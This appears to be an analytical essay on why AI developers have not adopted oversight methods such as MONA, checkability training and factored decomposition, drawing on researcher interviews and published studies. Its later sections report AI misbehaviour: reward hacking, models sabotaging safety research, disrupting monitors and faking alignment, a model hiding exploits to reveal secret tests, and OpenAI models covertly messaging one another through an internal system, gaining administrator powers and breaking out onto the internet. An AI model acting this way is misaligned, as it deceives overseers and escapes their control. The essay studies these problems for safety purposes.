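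Leike's example was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator. OpenAI launched it with cautious safety measures that got in the way of some legitimate uses, while Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and became more popular. He acknowledged that this was only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways.

He was much less worried about AI systems that do alignment research, because they don't compete for customers. He thought a tax of 10 or even 100 times might be acceptable for them, provided it didn't compound. It would compound if every new generation of models needed its own round of alignment work and the tax grew from one generation to the next.

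Anthropic's decomposition researchers also wanted to keep methods that reduce accuracy for high-stakes work, and they were unsure whether such methods could compete elsewhere. Their 2023 announcement, *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, listed as an open question whether overseeing a model's reasoning could compete with training it on outcomes. One reader doubted that anyone would choose a less capable model for the sake of faithful reasoning. One of the researchers replied that a developer with good intentions would want to be able to make that trade, for example when using AI for alignment research.

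The Anthropic researcher who wrote that the teams were leaving chain-of-thought work thought there was good reason for the change, but did not explain it. A comment from another of the researchers in the same discussion may help. That researcher found the results so far discouraging for ordinary chain of thought as a means of oversight, and wanted training methods with better guarantees. The concern was whether the approach worked, rather than whether it reduced accuracy.

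The most specific explanation concerns MONA. In 2025, a reader of the MONA blog post asked why companies weren't already using the method if it worked. Rohin Shah, a co-author who leads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, replied that it was tricky for a company's employee to speculate about this in public. He added that he could suggest improvements to any leading developer, so he evidently did not take companies' inaction as proof that the method was useless. But he also said developers probably did not want MONA yet, because little serious reward hacking was going on, let alone the multi-step kind.

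Shah was more positive by the end of the year, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and produces a podcast. He stressed that he was speaking for himself and not for Google. The host, Rob Wiblin, dates the recording to 4 December 2025, although the directory Play Podcasts lists the episode under 2 June 2026. The remarks therefore predate the reward hacking that researchers reported in 2026.

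When Wiblin asked whether companies might soon use MONA on their leading models, Shah said it was plausible. The method matters only when a company trains agents by reinforcement learning over many steps and a fairly long period. He thought such training had really begun only in 2025, and to different degrees at different companies. He was unsure how big a problem reward hacking was, but he thought it quite plausible that companies should use MONA straight away if multi-step hacking became a big problem.

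Shah also speculated that MONA would make current models more capable because an overseer judges each action, though the paper does not test this. Suppose an agent takes 50 actions and fails because of one of them. Ordinary training uses only the final result, so it tends to make all 50 less likely and needs many attempts to identify the bad one. An overseer who judges each action can mark down only the bad one.

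In his view, this would require much more human input. As a hypothetical example, if training used a million attempts of 50 actions each, and a person needed a minute to judge each action, the judging would take 50 million minutes, or more than 800,000 hours. A company could have a model do most of the judging, as DeepMind did in its coding experiment, but would then have to trust that model's judgement.

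### Price

Leike's explanation fits two of the four methods well. Checkability training lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and factored decomposition used more computing power than an ordinary chain of thought and was less accurate. If customers would abandon a model over a 10% tax, neither method could go into a commercial product without large improvements.

Lost accuracy explains the fate of the other two methods less well. Nobody has measured how MONA affects performance on ordinary agent tasks, so developers could not have rejected it because of a known loss. Handing a model's steps to a solver raised accuracy on most benchmarks when researchers introduced it, yet developers did not visibly adopt it as a general way of answering questions. A more likely reason is that everyday questions are hard to translate into programs.

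Anthropic has also accepted an overhead larger than 10%. Its Constitutional Classifiers filter a model's inputs and outputs to block material on subjects such as chemical weapons. The version Anthropic described in early 2025 added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model and led the model to refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. Anthropic still put classifiers of this kind around Claude Opus 4 when it released the model in May 2025. The company could no longer rule out that the model would help people make such weapons, and its safety policy called for stronger protection in that case.

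So a developer will sometimes accept substantial drawbacks when it has identified a particular danger and written down in advance how it will respond. No developer appears to have such a policy requiring checkable solutions or isolated subquestions. The classifiers are also easier to adopt because they leave the model itself unchanged. Anthropic could report the same benchmark scores with or without them, whereas the lower accuracy from checkability training would appear in every comparison with a competitor.

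Another test of Leike's argument is how developers treat their internal systems. If competition for customers were the main obstacle, developers should be more willing to use oversight methods that reduce accuracy on internal AI systems that help with alignment research. No developer appears to have reported doing this with any of the four methods. This is only slight evidence against competition as the whole explanation, because developers disclose even less about internal systems than about products. Shah's remarks are similar evidence. He expects a company to speed up safety research by devoting computing power to the same AI systems that speed up its other research, and he did not suggest building a slower system that is easier to check.

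Developers have accepted delays as well. OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer and more aligned before releasing it in March 2023. In July 2025, the company postponed an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, for more safety tests. In Leike's terms, these delays are a tax on time, not performance. A delay can be expensive, but it ends, while a performance tax lasts as long as the model is on sale. A company's willingness to wait a few months is therefore poor evidence that it would sell a less accurate model.

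Leike and Shah both think common rules would make the drawbacks of oversight easier to accept. Leike's warning about competitive markets applies where nobody enforces alignment standards on everyone. Wiblin asked Shah whether Google DeepMind could limit how much thinking its models do without writing it down. Shah said it could, but that he would prefer an industry standard because it would be more stable than one company acting alone.

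### A method with no accuracy cost

Lost accuracy doesn't seem to fully explain why developers passed over some oversight methods. In 2023, OpenAI's researchers reported that process supervision, which scores each step of a solution, gave better results on mathematics problems than scoring only the final answer. But in January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek listed process reward models, which do this scoring, among the unsuccessful attempts in its report on the reasoning model R1.

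DeepSeek gave practical reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to tell where one step ends and the next begins, or whether an intermediate step is right. Models did not label steps reliably, and people could not label enough of them. When a model scored the steps during training, the model being trained learned to exploit the scorer. Retraining the scorer took more computing power and complicated the process.

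The two results are compatible because the companies used the scores differently. OpenAI's researchers used them to pick the best of many finished solutions, and DeepSeek agreed that they were useful for that. DeepSeek had trouble when it used them as a reward in large-scale reinforcement learning, where a model has thousands of chances to find the scorer's weaknesses. OpenAI's result also depended on a lot of human labour to supervise each step of the solutions. Kirchner and colleagues described this supervision as expensive and designed checkability training to need only the final answers.

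A penalty measured in a research paper may therefore be a poor guide to whether a method will work in production. This matters for MONA, which also requires a developer to divide a task into steps and judge each one, and for checkability training, where the prover searches for weaknesses in the verifier throughout training.

The comparison is limited because DeepSeek wanted higher scores rather than better oversight, and might have tried harder if it had cared about the steps for their own sake. Another developer with more money for human labels might also have succeeded. Still, DeepSeek said plainly that it had tried a step-by-step method and given it up, and it did not give lost accuracy on finished answers as a reason.

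### Changing one model without breaking it

Shah's interview suggests that these methods may be hard to adopt because a single model has to meet so many requirements, which has little to do with how much accuracy any particular method loses. He said that Gemini, Google's main AI model, has to satisfy perhaps 100 requirements at once, including following instructions, behaving safely, running fast and speaking many languages, all with one set of weights. A change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly make something unrelated worse. For example, his team may add safety examples to the later stages of training, find that the model has become worse at some other task, and have to leave the examples out.

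As a result, he said, a company can make only a few safety changes at a time, even when it cares about safety. He advised outside researchers to think of companies as apathetic, not hostile, and to show what a company would need to do and why this would not harm its other goals. He wanted researchers to report how much computing power a method needs, how long it keeps users waiting, and how many teams would have to coordinate. In his experience, datasets, tests and monitors are fairly easy to adopt. Filters outside the model are easier to update than its weights.

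By these standards, the four methods are hard to adopt. In factored decomposition, a model must answer some subquestions before it can write others, so the user waits for each answer. Checkability training needs a second model and several rounds of training. MONA changes how reinforcement learning assigns credit, which is central to how companies now train agents. A developer would also have to decide what counts as a step in every training environment. To use a solver, a developer has to connect a language model to separate software and handle every question that does not fit the solver.

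The accidents at Anthropic make this explanation more believable. To keep the chain of thought out of the reward, a developer only has to leave something out, but Redwood Research describes how Anthropic exposed the reasoning of several models to the reward anyway. A company would have many more chances to make mistakes with a method that requires a new kind of reward in each environment.

| Method | Reported cost | What a developer has to change | What happened |
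|---|---|---|---|
| Process supervision | No loss of accuracy on mathematics, but many labels for steps | The reward in training | DeepSeek tried it and gave it up |
| Constitutional Classifiers | 23.7% more computing and a few more refusals | Filters around the model | Anthropic deployed them |
| Checkability training | About 20 percentage points on school mathematics | The reward, plus a second model to train | No reported use on a released model |
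| MONA | Unknown on ordinary tasks, and many more judgements | The way training assigns credit to each action | No reported use on a released model |

In these four cases, how deep into training a change has to go is a better predictor of adoption than the reported loss in performance. But four cases are too few to establish a rule, and the classifiers also addressed a danger that Anthropic considered urgent. Shah described only his own company in any detail. He also has an interest in this explanation, because it makes a company that leaves a safety method unused look busy rather than unwilling.

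He said that his team now needs people who will get obvious improvements into the product more than it needs people who look for the ideal method and write a paper about it. When Wiblin asked which outside research had helped Google DeepMind most, he named Redwood Research's work on AI control, which studies how to safely use a model that may be working against its developer. Much of that work concerns monitors, which a company can add without retraining the model.

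Shah also said he will refuse if people ask a company to spend resources just to show that it takes safety seriously. A researcher who wants a company to give up accuracy would therefore have to convince someone like him that the method prevents a real problem. Measurements of faithfulness or legibility alone may not be enough.

### Cheaper ways to deal with the same problem

A developer may also pass over a costly method because it has found a cheaper one. The clearest case is inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells a model during training that a certain kind of bad behaviour is acceptable, then removes that instruction when people use the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) give the cost of oversight as a reason for the technique in *Inoculation Prompting*, writing that developers sometimes train on imperfect signals and that improving those signals can be "expensive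 or infeasible". Two of the researchers worked at Anthropic, so this is about as close as anyone connected with a developer has come to saying that better oversight cost too much.

*Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) describes a related experiment at Anthropic, in which models that learned to hack their rewards also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained. They sabotaged safety research, disrupted monitors, framed colleagues and pretended to be aligned. The researchers then applied the technique by changing one line of the models' training instructions to make reward hacking acceptable. This reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90%, although the models still hacked their rewards more than 99% of the time.

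Their explanation is that a model learns from what its actions mean as well as from the actions themselves. A model that is rewarded for cheating against instructions may learn to be the kind of system that disobeys, but it would not learn this from the same cheating if it had permission.

Anthropic appears to have put the technique into production quickly. A blogger's summary of the experiment, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, reports that the company is already using it to train Claude. This is second-hand and does not name a version of Claude, so it does not qualify for the highest grade of adoption, which requires the developer's own account. But it is more than anyone has reported for the four oversight methods. The likely reason is that a developer only has to edit a prompt, with no new reward, extra model or human labels.

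Inoculation prompting does not replace MONA, however, because it leaves in place the agent's incentive to set up a hack over several steps, which MONA removes. Inoculation prompting instead tries to stop the hacking from spreading into worse behaviour. A customer whose coding agent writes useless tests would benefit from MONA but might not benefit from inoculation prompting, since a model that doesn't become malicious can still cheat.

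Anthropic found it hard to choose a good inoculation prompt in advance, because how strongly a prompt brings out a behaviour does not reliably predict how well it inoculates against that behaviour. In some cases, more passes through the training data weakened the effect. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, adds that nobody understands well why the technique works, and that its developers recommend it as one defence among several.

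Developers have other easy options. They can make training environments harder to cheat in, which Rogero says generally reduces hacking, or penalise patterns of activity that they recognise as cheating. Qwen, the language model team at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that such penalties reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. When the team blocked some commands that agents used to find answers on the code-sharing site GitHub, the agents tried others. These measures depend on someone recognising the hack, whereas MONA was meant for hacks that nobody recognises.

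Asking a model to behave is even easier, but it did little to prevent reward hacking in a 2025 test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Rogero, a model hacked its reward 80% of the time with the original instructions and 70% of the time when METR asked it not to. When METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, the rate was 95%.

A developer might feel little pressure to adopt MONA because substitutes are available. This reason explains less well what happened to factored decomposition and checkability training, because none of MONA's substitutes makes a model's work easier for a person to check. The closest substitute for those two methods is monitoring the chain of thought, which became practical once models reasoned at length in writing.

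### Researchers who moved on

Changes in staff and interests may explain the lack of follow-up research. Three of the six people who wrote OpenAI's checkability paper, Harri Edwards, Jan Leike and Yuri Burda, had left by the time it came out. At Anthropic, the teams turned to other subjects within weeks of publishing. The core MONA team at Google DeepMind also moved on, although Farquhar and colleagues had said at the end of their blog post that they would do more in this area and might hire for it.

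The departures from OpenAI probably mattered less than you would expect from their number. The paper lists Kirchner and Chen as equal lead authors and marks three others as having left. Kirchner and Chen could presumably have explained the method to a team that wanted to use it. But OpenAI did lose Leike, who had thought for years about how to make such methods practical, and a senior supporter can matter more to a project's future than someone who knows the code.

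It is also hard to tell whether projects stalled because their researchers left, or whether the researchers left because the work no longer looked promising. The Anthropic researcher's remark about good reasons suggests that people were leaving unpromising work in 2023. The MONA team attributed its own move only to "a variety of reasons", which could cover anything from a reorganisation to disappointing results.

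Some companies may not have noticed the research. Wiblin thought the MONA paper had received surprisingly little attention. Shah suggested that work from Google DeepMind often spreads less widely because its safety team has historically been in London, while many ideas in the field spread by word of mouth in San Francisco. That could explain why OpenAI or Anthropic overlooked MONA, but not why Google DeepMind didn't use it, since one of the paper's authors leads the team there responsible for this kind of safety work.

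### Whether there is still too little reward hacking

Shah's reason for not using MONA in early 2025 was that serious reward hacking was rare. His explanation has some support, because his team treated jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, the same way. For years, he said, outsiders criticised companies for failing to stop jailbreaks. Google DeepMind had not tried to stop them because it did not think its models were capable enough for misuse to do serious harm. It began working on defences once the models improved.

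The evidence on reward hacking has changed a lot since he wrote that comment. Rogero's review, published in September 2026, collects much of it. Rogero works at MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, but most of his examples come from developers and independent evaluators. METR reported that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the task in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of one test. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at software problems. The model classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where Claude had looked up a known solution instead of working one out.

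These cases make it hard to argue that serious reward hacking is rare, but some are not the kind MONA was meant to prevent. Most come from tests of finished models and do not show how training produced the behaviour. Looking up an answer may also take only one action, which would put it outside MONA's scope. An overseer who saw an agent search for the official solution could withhold approval with or without MONA.

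Some newer cases do involve several steps. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, which it could then use in later submissions. This closely resembles the hack in DeepMind's coding experiment, because the early action looks like ordinary work and helps the model only later.

The most serious case happened during training at OpenAI. According to Rogero, the company's models exploited an internal software management system for more than two months. They first used it to pass messages to one another, and later had administrator powers over it. OpenAI did not find out until the system crashed in early July 2026. The company closed the gaps and continued training, but within days the models found another way to communicate through the system. They later broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI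 models and tests, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been given.

This case meets almost every condition set out in the MONA paper. The behaviour took many steps and did serious harm, and the people in charge did not notice it. Ordinary training can strengthen an early action, such as leaving a message for another agent, because of the rewards that follow. Under MONA, the action would earn a reward only if an overseer thought it was a good idea at the time. But nobody has tested MONA on large groups of cooperating agents, and an overseer might well approve a message that looks like routine coordination.

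More capable models do not always hack more. Cursor found that they generally did, except among GPT models. Another group found the same pattern, except among Claude models, and a third found that more capable models hacked less overall. So the need for a method like MONA may not grow steadily with each generation of models, though more capable models do seem to find more elaborate hacks when they hack.

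Farquhar and colleagues had advised developers to improve their monitoring before turning to MONA, and monitoring has since become less dependable. In a 2026 assessment of incidents in which Claude had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It also wrote that it was getting harder to improve monitoring and to reduce reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

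The absence of serious hacking was therefore a good reason not to use MONA in early 2025, but it no longer is. If developers still aren't using it, the more likely reasons are the number of judgements it needs, the difficulty of changing how a leading model learns, and the lack of any test on ordinary agent tasks. Anthropic's response to the incidents fits this explanation, because it made the kind of changes that Shah described as easy. It added tests for the behaviour it had missed, including a task with no legitimate solution, and it credits changes to its training environments with reducing biased reasoning, one of the underlying problems.
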